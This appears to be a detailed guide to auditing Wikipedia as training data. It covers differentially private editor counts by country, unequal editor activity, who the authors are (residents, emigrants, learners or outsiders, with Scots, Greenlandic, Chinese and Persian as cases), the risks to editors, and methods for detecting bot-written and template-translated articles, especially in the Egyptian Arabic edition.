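2. For each count, a program drew a random number from a Laplace distribution, which makes numbers near zero the most likely and larger ones, positive or negative, increasingly rare. The scale of the distribution is 1 / ε. The Foundation chose a privacy setting of ε = 0.1, so the scale was 10.
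3. The Foundation added the random number to the true count and published only the sum.

Suppose the published count is 503, and an observer already knows 500 of the people in the group. The observer wants to know whether one more person belongs to it. If not, the true count is 500 and the noise was +3. If so, the true count is 501 and the noise was +2. With this distribution, either explanation can be at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, times as likely as the other. An observer who started with even odds can therefore become at most

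e^0.1 / (e^0.1 + 1) = 52.5%

sure that the person is in the group. That is the worst case, and an observer who knows less about the other editors will usually learn less.

This guarantee covers one account in one month. Privacy losses add up across accounts and months, so someone with two accounts has a worst-case loss of 0.2 that month. If an observer assumes that a person edited from Russia all year or not at all, the loss over twelve months is up to 1.2, which in the worst case could raise the observer's certainty from 50% to 77%. The Foundation's published examples treat each month separately, so they don't show the combined loss.

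The released figures show between about 24,700 and 33,700 editors a month, of whom roughly 450 to 550 made 100 or more edits. The monthly total fell from 29,105 in September 2022 to 24,930 in August 2023. About 95% of the random numbers added as noise lie between −30 and 30, so noise can't explain that fall. The number of editors who made 100 or more edits fell from 503 to 467 over the same period, and noise could account for much of that. In a small edition with eight editors in a country, noise this large would make the count useless.

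Noise also does little to protect groups. *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees* (Adeleye, Berghel et al., 2023) describes how the Foundation used the same approach to publish page views by country. The paper warns that such figures can reveal how active a minority-language group is within a country, and that the government might then persecute the group. Partly for this reason, the Foundation withheld data for some countries despite the noise. It also removed every count that was below 90 after noise was added, mainly because the noise made small counts unreliable. A similar cut-off for editor counts would remove most small languages from the data.

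The Foundation also has a set of editor counts, protected by added noise, that covers July 2023 onwards. In the discussion that kzimmerman started, one developer called this set "strictly better" than the ranges and wanted it to replace them.

### A few people make most of the edits

All these figures are counts of people, but editors differ enormously in how much they write. *Teams Without Teams* (Baillie-Dawe, Bothorel and Jullien, 2026) examines 52,437 medical articles in the English edition. Excluding bots, nearly two million editors had made 10.4 million edits to these articles. About two thirds of the editors had made a single edit, and more than 90% had made five or fewer.

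Researchers often measure this kind of inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone makes the same number of edits and approaches 1 if one person makes them all. If nine people make one edit each and a tenth makes 91, the coefficient is 0.81. In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) calculated the coefficient for each month of English Wikipedia's history and found that it has stayed at about 0.8 for article edits since 2005. The share of edits by the most active 1% has grown. They excluded edits by people without an account, many of whom edit only once, so inequality among all editors may be greater.

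Small groups of editors dominate Wikipedia in other languages too. *Global Patterns of Knowledge* (Matsui, Toriumi and colleagues, 2025) examined articles on science, cooking, conspiracy theories and controversial subjects in more than 150 language editions, and found this pattern in all four areas.

A country's share of the editors can therefore be very different from its share of the text. The 71 or more very active editors in Mexico could have written more than the 211 or more in Spain if a few of the most prolific lived in Mexico. An auditor can't check this, because the public file doesn't give edits per country. The Foundation used to publish those figures, until at least 2014. In a later discussion that Pamputt began, a developer said that edit counts were somewhat less sensitive than editor counts, but that publishing them again was not a priority.

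Edit counts are also an imperfect measure of text, because one edit may correct a comma or add a complete article. A better approach is to use the public histories to add up how much of the surviving text each account wrote, then find the smallest number of accounts that together wrote half of it. This works for every edition, including those of protected countries, because it doesn't require anyone's location. *Wikipedia Community Health Dashboards* (Denina, Aliprandi and colleagues, 2026) offers a quicker look, with charts for each edition that show how many of its very active editors joined in each five-year period. If most joined before 2010, the edition depends on a group that is not being replaced.

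### What a location leaves out

Even an exact count of editors by country would show only where people connect to the internet, not their nationality. INE's *Spaniards residing abroad* (2026), from Spain's statistics office, gives 212,812 Spanish nationals living in Mexico at the start of this year. Any who edit Wikipedia from there count as editors in Mexico. Knowing their nationality wouldn't tell us much about them either, since 73% of all registered Spaniards abroad were born outside Spain.

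Knowing an editor's country is also not enough to identify their mother tongue. An editor in Peru who writes in Spanish may have grown up speaking Quechua. The data also lack class and region, so a lawyer in Mexico City and a farm worker in Chiapas would look the same. This matters if, as seems likely, most of a country's contributions come from city residents with good internet connections and free time.

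Some locations are wrong. If an editor uses a VPN, which sends internet traffic through a computer elsewhere, often in another country, the Foundation's count may place the editor in that country. People have most reason to use a VPN where the government blocks or watches Wikipedia, so some editors from protected countries may still appear in the public file, as editors in the Netherlands or Singapore.

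### The editor survey

An auditor has to rely on the Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Insights* survey for gender and ethnicity. In the latest round with published results, from March and April 2024, 80% of respondents identified as men, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, while 4% preferred not to answer. The total exceeds 100% because people could choose more than one category. Women are about half of the world's population, so their representation ratio is about 0.28.

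These percentages come from Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025). Wiki Education is a nonprofit that brings American students and academics to Wikipedia, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the gaps, but the data are the Foundation's. The survey also covers ethnicity in the United States:

| Group | Share of US editors | Share of US population | Ratio |
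|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80.3% | 71% | 1.13 |
| Black or African American | 3% | 14.2% | 0.21 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 3.2% | 19.5% | 0.16 |

These gaps exist within a single country, where a location count would show nothing unusual.

Wikimedia Phabricator's *Community Insights 2026* describes how the survey works. Staff draw a sample of active editors, divided into groups, from the Foundation's records and invite them through Wikipedia's email function. They then delete duplicates and responses from people who gave the same answer to every question, and weight the rest so that each group counts in proportion to its share of editors.

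Weighting corrects only for characteristics the Foundation already knows for everyone, such as which edition a person works on, and the Foundation doesn't know everyone's gender. If 20% of editors were women but they answered the survey only two thirds as often as men, women would make up 14% of respondents, the same figure as in 2024. If women answered more often than men, their true share would be below 14%. The survey also misses people who have no account, have no email address on file, or have turned off messages.

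The Foundation sent the 2026 invitations on 16 April, and the project page listed no results by June. According to the team's work log on Wikimedia Phabricator, this round uses different survey software, no longer sends a second confirmation email, and omits the automated reminders used in 2024. Staff reported a response rate similar to earlier years, but a different mix of people may have responded, so a small change in the share of women between 2024 and 2026 would not be good evidence of a real change among editors.

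The survey offers little information about any single small edition. The 2022 questionnaire came in 29 languages, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa, so editors of the Swahili or Yoruba Wikipedia had to answer in another language or skip the survey. A worldwide average also mostly describes the large editions, above all the English one. An edition with 30 active editors may have only a handful of respondents, too few for a useful percentage. An auditor could instead write to all 30 and ask where they live and who they are.

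## Telling residents, emigrants, learners and outsiders apart

Even when an auditor knows where an editor lives, they still need to establish whether the editor has a good command of the language and whether the editor lives in, or comes from, the community that speaks it. The phrase "native speaker" combines the two, but they need separate evidence. A model can learn good grammar from a fluent outsider whose text doesn't add to the community's share of authors, while a community member who barely knows the language adds to that share but teaches the model bad grammar.

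| | Commands the language | Does not command it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lives in or comes from the community** | A Hongkonger who writes Cantonese | A Danish official in Greenland who puts an article through translation software |
| **Neither** | A German who has studied Greenlandic | An American teenager who makes up Scots |

In some places, many residents don't speak the local language. Eurac Research's *Greenland* reports that Danes fill many of Greenland's administrative jobs, often without speaking Greenlandic.

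A learner can have an excellent command of a language. Susan Ross, whom the National Library of Scotland hired in 2017 to develop the Scottish Gaelic Wikipedia, learned Gaelic as a teenager and has a doctorate in Gaelic studies. People can also come from a community without living in it. Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia wars* (2021) quotes Deryck Chan, a veteran Hong Kong editor and an administrator of the Cantonese edition, who had moved to Britain. Chan is a diaspora author, meaning someone who writes in the language of their community of origin while living elsewhere. Counting Hong Kong's editors by residence rather than by origin would exclude Chan.

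### Scots: an outsider without the language

Scots is a close relative of English that people speak in Lowland Scotland and parts of Ulster. In August 2020, a Reddit user pointed out that one account had written a huge number of the articles on the Scots Wikipedia. The account belonged to an American teenager who barely knew Scots. One reporter described the articles as English with a put-on Scottish accent, and Robert McColl Millar, a linguist at the University of Aberdeen, said they showed very limited knowledge of modern or historical Scots.

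National Geographic's *Can TikTok resurrect Scots?* puts the teenager's share of the edition at half, while other sources put it at a third. The teenager's account created nearly 23,000 articles, and the edition had about 55,000 in 2018, which gives a share of roughly 42%. The share of the text could be higher or lower, depending on the length of the articles.

Anyone checking the public page histories could have seen years earlier that one account dominated the edition, but not that its owner couldn't write Scots. Readers' complaints were also poor evidence about any particular author, because some critics objected to written Scots itself. In 2008, when the edition had only about 2,200 articles and the teenager had probably not started editing, a newspaper's literary editor was already calling it a parody at worst. That year a Conservative politician dismissed it as a cheap attempt to create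 a language. By 2014, an editor had proposed closing it in the mistaken belief that it was a practical joke.

Scots also has no single standard. As National Geographic reports, the Doric of Aberdeenshire differs from the Scots of Ayrshire and Galloway, and both differ from Glaswegian. A judge from Glasgow might reject good Doric. An auditor should therefore show each sample to speakers from several regions, without naming the author, and mix in text by known Scots writers. If speakers from only one region find a sample natural, it may be in their dialect. If speakers from every region reject it while accepting the known writers' text, the author probably doesn't know Scots.

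The teenager apologised, and editors deleted most of the articles. The edition shrank to about 40,000 articles in 2021 and has about 34,000 today. But a corpus that includes a 2019 copy still contains the deleted text, so an auditor needs to know when the developers copied the edition.

### Greenlandic: a learner in charge and almost no Greenlanders

Kenneth Wehr, the administrator of Greenlandic Wikipedia, was a German who had learned Greenlandic and could judge the language in its articles. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that he had found nearly all of them were written by people who didn't speak it. According to Eurac Research, many of these writers had used translation software, which produced grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd claims.

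The edition closed that month. MF-W (2025) explained the decision in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* on behalf of the Language Committee, which approves and closes language editions. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and the edition had hardly grown in five years. Most articles were short or unintelligible. The only active administrator had to keep deleting machine-made nonsense that could misrepresent the language, and there was no community to take over the work. People in Greenland also seemed to view the project negatively. Any text worth keeping would move to the Incubator, a site where volunteers prepare new editions.

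Wehr's deletions could improve the Greenlandic in the remaining text without adding anything written by Greenlanders. An auditor who tested only language quality might therefore have approved a thoroughly cleaned edition even though almost no Greenlanders had written for it.

Schooling may help explain why so few took part. Danish is the main language of teaching from upper secondary school onwards, and the University of Greenland lacks Greenlandic materials and qualified lecturers, according to Eurac Research. The Greenlanders with the most practice in formal writing may have got it in Danish. Standard Greenlandic is based on the west coast dialect, so speakers of East Greenlandic and of Inuktun in the far north have to learn it for school and official business. A test for native writing could misclassify these residents as outsiders.

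A Wikipedia edition can do better than this with only a few writers. Wikimedia Norge's *From the incubator to the world* (2020) quotes a contributor to the Inari Sámi Wikipedia who counted about seven or eight people involved in creating it. Inari Sámi, a language of northern Finland, has only a few hundred speakers. Even if only one of the contributors was a native speaker, the edition had more native-speaking contributors per speaker of the language than the Greenlandic edition had in twenty years.

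The Wikipedia in Nawat, an indigenous language of El Salvador, became an official edition in January 2026. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) reports that it spent 16 years in the Incubator, dormant for much of that time, until a group revived it by recruiting and training people. Nawat has few native speakers left, so many of its writers are probably learners. If they are Salvadorans reviving a language of their own country, their mistakes are a problem for a grammar model, but their choice of subjects is still evidence about the community.

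### Chinese: origin and location give different answers

Editors of the Chinese Wikipedia generally know Chinese, but it is hard to find out where they come from. Mainland China blocked the Chinese edition in 2015, four years before it blocked the other language editions, but mainlanders were already under-represented before then. From April 2010 to March 2011, 37.8% of edits came from Taiwan, 26.2% from Hong Kong, 17.7% from the mainland, 6.1% from the United States and 2.3% from Canada.

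The mainland, Taiwan and Hong Kong then had about 1,340 million, 23 million and 7 million people. If the target population is everyone in these three places, and only edits from them are counted, the representation ratio was about 0.22 for the mainland, 28 for Taiwan and 63 for Hong Kong. An edit from Hong Kong was therefore very weak evidence of what a typical Chinese speaker writes, but good evidence of what a typical Hongkonger writes.

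In a table of country data for September 2019, Smallbones lists at least 51 very active editors of the Chinese edition in the United States, more than for any other edition except English, though the accompanying text gives the figure as 11 to 20. Some of these editors were presumably emigrants or students. Others may have lived in China and used a VPN with an American server.

Editors in mainland China have to use proxies or VPNs to edit Wikipedia. A contributor to The Signpost (2019) explains that Wikipedia allows people to edit through a proxy only if their account has an "IP block exempt" flag. Wikipedia publishes a list of accounts with this flag, which an auditor can use to look for possible mainland editors. The list will include people elsewhere who need proxies for other reasons, and miss mainlanders who gave up because they couldn't get the flag. GPPi's *China's VPN Crackdown* (2026)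 reports that VPNs have become harder to get in China, and that outsiders find it harder to estimate how many people there use them.

Published descriptions of Chinese Wikipedia's editors contradict each other. Wikimedia's figures for January 2021 put most of them in Taiwan and Hong Kong. That July, Hong Kong Free Press described the edition as dominated by mainland users and counted 38 mainlanders, 20 Taiwanese, 17 Hongkongers and one person from Macau among its 76 administrators. Fast Company Middle East's *The war over Chinese Wikipedia is a warning for the open internet* describes hundreds of volunteers in the mainland as a small part of the community, yet puts mainland editors in the majority in 2014. A mainland majority in 2014 is hard to reconcile with the figures for 2010–11, or with a 2013 report that most active editors came from Hong Kong and Taiwan.

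Part of the disagreement may arise because Wikimedia counts connections while journalists and editors talk about where people are from. A Hong Kong editor told the BBC (*Wikipedia in Chinese editing war of words*) that many of the pro-Beijing editors were patriotic citizens living outside China. A Taiwanese candidate in a disputed election for administrator lived in the United States. Another editor came from Shanxi, had studied in the United States and lived in Jiangsu, according to their profile. An auditor should record origin and residence in separate columns, and leave a cell blank where there is no evidence.

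### Persian: emigrants and residents on the same sites

The public country data omit Iran, so they don't show how much of the Persian edition emigrants write. Iran's censorship also worked differently from China's. In 2013, Collin Anderson and Nima Nazeri scanned 800,000 Persian Wikipedia pages and found that Iran blocked 963 of them. Many of the blocked pages were about government rivals, minority religions or criticism of the police. Just under half were biographies, some of people whom the authorities had allegedly detained or killed. Residents could read and edit nearly everything else.

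Emigrants may therefore have written a large share of the edition's most sensitive pages, even if they wrote only a small share of the whole edition. An auditor could test this by comparing who wrote the 963 blocked pages with who wrote similar pages that Iran did not block, since an average for the whole edition would hide any difference.

Elsewhere on the Persian web, emigrants and residents also appeared side by side. Hossein Derakhshan, who lived in Canada, started what was probably the first Persian blog in 2001 and wrote instructions in Persian for others. By 2004, a census had found 64,000 Persian blogs. Many people in Iran took up blogging after the authorities closed newspapers, and by 2005 the government had arrested dozens of bloggers. The news site Rooz, which appeared in 2005 and was registered in France, relied mostly on exiled journalists but also ran articles by people in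 Iran, including the Nobel laureate Shirin Ebadi. Labeling the whole domain "diaspora" would misclassify the articles by residents.

### Evidence about an author's language and origin

Many Wikipedia editors state on their profiles how well they know each language, from basic to native. This evidence is easy to collect, and the editors chose to publish it. But learners may overrate themselves, and people with reason to fear identification may leave the profile blank.

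Wikipedia also records the time of every edit, which usually shows when an editor sleeps. Someone in Taipei who sleeps from 1 to 7 a.m. leaves a daily gap from 17:00 to 23:00 in universal time. Someone in New York with the same habits leaves it from 06:00 to 12:00 in winter. A VPN doesn't change this pattern, so an auditor could use the gap to distinguish a resident of China who connects through an American server from an emigrant in New York. The gap can't distinguish mainland China from Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macau, Singapore or Malaysia, which all share a time zone. Tehran and Kabul are only an hour apart, so they are hard to tell apart too. Night shifts and insomnia also cause errors, and ten edits are too few to show a pattern.

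Spelling and vocabulary are better evidence of where someone went to school than of where they live now, because emigrants often keep the forms they learned as children. Writers in Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional Chinese characters, and those in mainland China, Singapore and Malaysia use simplified ones. The word for pineapple is *fengli* in Taiwan, *boluo* in the mainland and *huangli* in Singapore and Malaysia. An editor who edits on an American sleep schedule and writes *fengli* in traditional characters is most likely a Taiwanese person in America.

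Chinese Wikipedia complicates this by automatically converting characters and regional words to suit each reader, so a crawled page may contain forms its author never typed. The auditor has to work from the stored, unconverted text. Because several people may have written one article, the auditor also has to trace the words to the edit that introduced them.

This method works better for some languages than others. Armenian has two written standards, and one of them, Western Armenian, is used mainly in the diaspora and has had its own Wikipedia since 2019. Uyghurs in China mostly use an Arabic-based script and those in Kazakhstan use Cyrillic, but exiles from China may keep the script they grew up with. Kurdish writers also use different scripts, but their choice depends mainly on dialect and country of origin. Tibetan and Tigrinya are written in the same script at home and abroad, so an auditor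 would have to look for subtler differences in wording. There seems to be no good published estimate of the diaspora's share of online text in these languages. Forum writers are even harder to place, since most forums don't publish members' locations and old posts may survive without their authors' profiles.

Interviews can establish facts that patterns in the text can't, such as when someone emigrated and what language they spoke at home. But the people who agree to talk may be the most partisan or the least afraid. It can also be uncertain who is behind an account. Hong Kong Free Press could not independently confirm that accounts with the same name on Wikipedia and on the Chinese messaging service QQ belonged to one person.

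### Classifiers for non-native and translated writing

Another approach is to train a classifier on text whose authors' backgrounds are known. *A Corpus of Native, Non-native and Translated Texts* (Nisioi and colleagues, 2016) provides a suitable collection for English. It contains European Parliament speeches, with the speakers' countries of origin, separated into native English, non-native English and translations into English. A classifier can learn which common words and grammatical patterns distinguish the three groups.

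A classifier's raw count needs correcting. Let t be the fraction of non-native texts it flags, f the fraction of native texts it flags by mistake, and q the fraction of all texts it flags. The true non-native share is then

p = (q − f) / (t − f).

If the classifier flags 90% of texts by non-native writers (t), 10% of texts by native writers (f) and 18% of an edition's texts overall, then non-native writers wrote 10% of the edition's texts. Half of the flagged texts are by native writers. The auditor can therefore estimate the share for the edition reasonably well but has no good grounds for accusing any individual author.

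The correction depends on the error rates. If f were 15%, the same count would imply a non-native share of 4%. Parliamentary speeches are a poor guide to the classifier's mistakes on encyclopedia articles or forum posts, so the auditor needs a new sample of texts by known authors in the same genre. For Scots, the sample must cover several dialects, and for Greenlandic there may be too few known authors to train a classifier. A classifier also tests only writing, so it would probably label a fluent German as native and might label a speaker of East Greenlandic as non-native.

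### The risk to authors

Police can also use any method that lets an auditor locate authors. Belarus is known to have imprisoned five people for editing Wikipedia, Saudi Arabia two and Syria one. Belarus detained Mark Bernstein in March 2022 over edits about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a court sentenced him to 15 days' detention and three years of restricted freedom. Fast Company Middle East reports that police in the Chinese province of Zhejiang announced a man's arrest in 2020 for using a VPN to read Wikipedia. In 2021, members of a mainland editors' chat group discussed reporting Hong Kong editors to the national security police.

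An auditor who matches sleep patterns to dialects should never publish the results by account, and should delete the individual labels once the totals are complete. Even totals can identify people in an edition with five editors. For a language under threat, a voluntary survey may be better than an accurate map, even if the survey has a wide margin of error.

### What diaspora text adds and distorts

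The argument for keeping diaspora text is strongest where residents can't publish. Hong Kong's *Apple Daily* closed in June 2021, and its online archive disappeared. Editors outside the authorities' reach can keep writing about events the paper covered. If an auditor removed everything by emigrants and exiles, more of the remaining text might come from residents, but it might also be more limited to what their government permits.

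Wikipedia's rules limit how much emigrants can preserve there. Editors must cite reliable published sources, so they can't rely on memory alone. Deryck Chan told Hong Kong Free Press that accounts widely accepted in Hong Kong may count as "highly suspect under Wikipedia rules" if they appeared only on social media. When a newspaper's archive disappears, an editor who has emigrated may have no more to cite than one still in Hong Kong.

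The argument against using diaspora text to represent residents is that emigrants are a selected group. Those with the money or education to leave may differ in class from those who stayed, and someone who left Iran after the 1979 revolution remembers a different country from someone who left in 2022. Exiled journalists also tend to have stronger political views than their former neighbours. Even a shared language and interest in history don't remove such differences. A Chinese Wikipedia user told the Taipei Times (2013) that editors from different regions had learned "totally different" things as children, which led to arguments when they edited the same pages.

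But the direction of the bias isn't obvious. According to the BBC's informant, many of the Chinese edition's pro-Beijing editors live abroad. If so, an auditor can't assume that emigrants are dissidents. However, the informant opposed those editors in the dispute and didn't say how many there were.

The evidence needed to settle a case depends on what the text is supposed to represent. For coverage, the auditor can list events and subjects that residents consider important, then check how many disappear when diaspora text is removed and whether independent records support that text. Chinese Wikipedia may allow a useful comparison, because former editors from the mainland have built a separate encyclopedia from a copy of it, and one of them told Fast Company Middle East that the new encyclopedia would obey the censors. Passages that remain in Wikipedia but are missing from the copy may have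 been censored, though editors may have cut some of them for ordinary reasons.

To test whether emigrants' opinions match those of residents, an auditor needs the opinions of people still living in the country, ideally from an anonymous survey they trust enough to answer honestly. The auditor can then compare these with text by emigrants, grouped by when they left and, if possible, by class and politics. If every group resembles the residents, emigrant text is a reasonable substitute on those questions. If only recent emigrants do, developers could give their text more weight. If the groups disagree with one another as much as with the residents, the text mainly reflects who happened to emigrate and write. Without such a survey, diaspora text may still be the best record of what happened in a country, but an auditor has no grounds for presenting the opinions in it as those of residents.

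## Detecting bot-written and machine-translated Wikipedia articles

An editor's location and first language matter only if the editor wrote the article, and on Wikipedia a program often did. Some programs run openly as registered bots. Others run from a person's ordinary account and use template translation, filling a fixed sentence pattern with machine-translated facts, sometimes hundreds of thousands of times. Many editors also put single articles through translation software, with or without correcting the result.

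An auditor should start with Wikipedia's records, which cover every article and are easy to check, and then examine the text itself. The records alone aren't enough, because the easiest check gives the wrong result for the Egyptian Arabic edition.

### Bot lists

Every Wikipedia edition publishes a list of accounts with bot status. An auditor can count bot-created articles by checking each article's creator against this list. Wikimedia's statistics also count any account with "bot" in its name as a bot.

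Detecting bot-written articles works well where bot owners declare themselves. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that bots created 99% of the articles in Cebuano, 90% of those in Waray, another Philippine language, and 68% of those in Swedish. Sverker Johansson's program, which wrote most of the Cebuano edition, also worked on the Swedish one. An edition with a high bot share can still contain many articles by people. At these rates, people wrote roughly 800,000 of the 2.6 million Swedish articles, but only about 60,000 of the 6.1 million Cebuano ones.

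In *Performance Implications of Using Unrepresentative Corpora in Arabic Natural Language Processing*, Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2023) ran the same check on January 2023 copies of the three Arabic Wikipedia editions.

| Edition | Articles | Created by listed bots | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 1,197,467 | 479,789 | 40.1% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1,616,530 | 15 | 0.001% |
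| Moroccan Arabic | 6,426 | 742 | 11.5% |

An auditor who stopped here would conclude that people wrote practically all of the Egyptian edition.

Bot shares can also change quickly in a small edition. By March 2024, one bot had created 3,285 of the 9,659 Moroccan articles, or 34%. If the two counts are comparable, bots produced most of the edition's growth in those 14 months. As with Scots, the text that ends up in the training data depends on when developers copied the edition.

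### Who created each article

The next step is to rank all accounts, not just listed bots, by the number of articles they created. Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues (2024) did this for the Egyptian edition in *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation*. One registered account had created 1,436,430 articles, or 88.57% of the total, and a second had created 113,468, or 6.99%. All other contributors together had created about 72,000. Neither of the two accounts was on the bot list, so their articles are all recorded as human work.

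The articles were created too quickly for this to be right. Alshahrani and colleagues (2022) found that the edition had about 20,000 articles in mid-2019 and nearly 1.6 million three years later, when it had 190 active users. In June 2020 alone it gained about 253,000 articles, or almost six a minute, while the English edition gained about 23,700.

Maher Baker, one of the edition's most active contributors, explained the method in a book called *How I Wrote a Million Wikipedia Articles*. As Alshahrani and colleagues summarise it, the process had five steps:

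1. Baker searched Wikidata, a database of facts that Wikipedia's editions share, for a list of similar items, such as footballers.
2. He wrote a pattern in English with blanks for details such as the player's name, date of birth, citizenship and birthplace.
3. A program filled in the blanks for every item on the list.
4. The program sent the English text to Google Translate, which returned Modern Standard Arabic.
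5. The program published the articles through the interface that Wikipedia provides for software.

Baker didn't explain how the Standard Arabic text became Egyptian Arabic. The researchers suspect that he replaced common words with Egyptian ones from a list, and that many articles are still largely in Standard Arabic. If they are right, the text is a poor guide even to the Egyptian dialect, let alone to what Egyptians think or know.

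Wikipedia requires approval to create articles in bulk, and neither account had it. Partly for this reason, Wikipedia's global administrators removed both accounts' administrator powers in the edition in May 2020, and the busiest month came right after.

"Created by a human account" therefore means only that nobody registered the account as a bot. But a high article count doesn't prove that a program was at work. The most productive ordinary account in the Standard Arabic edition had created 52,222 articles, which a very dedicated person could perhaps manage over many years. The pace is better evidence, because nobody types several articles a minute for days.

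The 88.57% is also the share of articles that one account created, which isn't quite the share that came from templates. In 2022, Alshahrani and colleagues credited the same account with 63% of the edition. The edition grew by only about 25,000 articles between the two counts, so most of the difference must come from the counting tools. One passage of the 2024 study puts template translations at 42.72% of the edition, but another treats all articles by the two leading accounts, 95.56% of the edition, as automated. The auditor can narrow this range by examining the articles.

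### The translation tool's tag

Wikipedia has its own translation tool, Content Translation, which gives editors a machine translation of an existing article to correct and publish. By 2022, editors had used it for more than 400,000 articles. The tool leaves a tag in the article's history, so an auditor can find these articles without reading them.

Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, combined this tag with a search for bots. The study compares how 20 language editions describe the same 150 concepts, from chemical elements to martyrdom, and Chen wanted to know whether automated articles were distorting the comparison. Chen audited 889 articles and flagged an article if it met any of three conditions:

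- its history had the Content Translation tag;
- the name of the account that created it ended in "bot";
- such accounts made up more than half of the editors in its last 30 revisions.

This rule flagged 13.3% of the articles overall. Swahili had the highest rate, at 41.5% (44 of 106 articles), followed by Hindi at 15% and Vietnamese at 13%. Most European editions had 7% or less. When Chen removed the flagged articles, the study's main results barely changed.

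The overall figure describes this sample, not Wikipedia as a whole. Three quarters of the sample came from Swahili, Hindi, Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian, for which Chen checked every usable article. The other 15 languages contributed 15 articles each, so one flagged article changes a language's rate by almost seven percentage points. The sampled concepts are also well known, and editors may treat articles on democracy or water quite differently from articles on villages and beetles, which bots often write in bulk.

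The rule misses bots whose names don't end in "bot", translations that editors pasted in from other software, and translations made before the translation tool existed. It can also flag an article that a person wrote if bots later fixed its links and categories. The tag records only that an editor used the tool, so a translation that the editor rewrote sentence by sentence gets the same tag as unedited machine output.

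An auditor could try to separate these cases by running the source article through translation software again and comparing the output with the published text. A near-perfect match would mean that the editor changed almost nothing. A poor match is harder to interpret because the software may have changed since the article was translated.

### Length and repeated phrases

Template programs tend to write short articles because they have few facts to work with. For their 2024 study, Alshahrani and colleagues extracted the text of the three Arabic editions with software that discards articles of fewer than 50 words. It removed 28% of the Standard Arabic articles and 30% of the Moroccan ones. The paper reports a 46% loss for the Egyptian edition, but its own counts imply 55%, since only 736,158 of 1,621,745 articles remained. The remaining Egyptian articles averaged 100 words, compared with 300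 in Standard Arabic and 170 in Moroccan.

An article's length alone is weak evidence of whether a bot wrote it. Volunteers in small languages write many stubs, and a program with a detailed database can produce long articles. An auditor should also check whether the developers used extraction software that drops the shortest articles, because those articles would never have reached the model.

Repeated phrases are much stronger evidence. The auditor counts how often each five-word sequence occurs in the edition, then does the same for ten-word sequences. People writing independently often share a five-word phrase but seldom a ten-word one, so the highest count should be much lower for ten-word sequences.

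| Edition | Most common five-word run | Most common ten-word run |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 141,880 | 38,790 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 222,964 | 222,935 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 5,172 | 2,586 |

In the Egyptian edition, the count hardly falls. The phrase comes from an explanation of the celestial sphere, apparently part of a template for articles on stars and galaxies. If it occurs once per article, about 30% of the articles that survived extraction contain the same passage. The passage uses the Egyptian word *elli* ("which"), which fits the researchers' suspicion that someone replaced common words in Standard Arabic text with Egyptian ones.

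The Standard Arabic edition also has templates. Its most common ten-word sequence comes from a census formula about the number of households in a place. The Moroccan figures are less useful because the most common sequences are formatting code that the extraction software failed to remove.

Counting phrases shows that templates exist but doesn't say which articles to remove. For that, Tatariya and colleagues compared the articles within each edition. They measured how similar two articles are by their Jaccard similarity,

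J = phrases in both articles / different phrases in the two articles combined,

and used a fast method called MinHash to find pairs with a similarity above 0.85. Across all the non-English editions, this step removed 28% of articles but only 8% of characters.

The share of articles that MinHash removed from each edition had a correlation of 0.63 with the edition's estimated bot share. However, MinHash removed fewer articles than bots had created.

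| Edition | Estimated bot-created articles | Articles MinHash removed |
|---|---|---|
| Cebuano | 99% | 80% |
| Swedish | 68% | 47% |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 40% | 15% |

The program misses some templated articles partly because its similarity threshold is fixed. Suppose two stubs have 20 phrases each. If they share 19, their similarity is 19/21, or 0.90, and the program removes one of them. If they share 18, their similarity is 18/22, or 0.82, and the program keeps both. In short articles, a different place name and population figure can be enough to keep the program from detecting a shared template.

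The step also removes pages that a person may have made by hand. Almost 60% of the Yoruba edition's 33,819 articles were exact copies of others, and many of these contained only one word, the heading for a list of references. Such pages inflate the article count whether a bot or a volunteer created them.

### Lexical variety

Text from templates also reuses the same vocabulary. This can be measured by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words, but the result depends heavily on the length of the text, because common words keep recurring and new ones become rarer as a text grows. The Standard and Egyptian editions both score 0.010, and the tiny Moroccan edition scores 0.082.

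Alshahrani and colleagues therefore also used the Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD). A program goes through the text and tracks the ratio of different words to all words. Each time the ratio falls to 0.72, the program records the length of that stretch in words, resets the ratio and continues. The score is the average length of these stretches, so a higher score means more varied vocabulary. The Moroccan edition scored 89.8, the Standard Arabic one 71.2 and the Egyptian one 45.7.

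The low Egyptian score is consistent with the other evidence, but the ranking of the Moroccan and Standard Arabic editions is less reliable. Moroccan Arabic has no standard spelling, so a program may count two spellings of one word as different words. Any leftover formatting code would also affect the score. The shares of bot-written articles don't establish how the two editions should rank either. The Standard Arabic edition had the larger share in 2023, but its bot articles were so short that they made up very little of the text.

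Lexical variety also depends on subject. An edition with many articles on villages or asteroids will have low variety even if people wrote them all. The measure works best for comparing articles on the same subject in the same language, such as one account's articles with everyone else's.

### A classifier built on these records

An auditor may want to classify each article, not just assess the edition as a whole. Alshahrani and colleagues built a classifier for the Egyptian edition and put it online. They used rules to choose training examples of both kinds of article.

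| | "Human-generated" | "Template-translated" |
|---|---|---|
| Created | before December 2019 | December 2019 to November 2023 |
| Edits | more than 5 | fewer than 5 |
| Editors | more than 3 | fewer than 3 |
| Type of editor | at least half human | at least half bots |
| Creator | anyone | one of the two leading accounts |
| Articles that qualified | 11,126 | 155,275 |

Several classifiers were trained on 80% of a sample containing 10,000 articles of each kind, then tested on the rest. The best classifiers were 100% accurate, and most reached that accuracy using only the number of edits.

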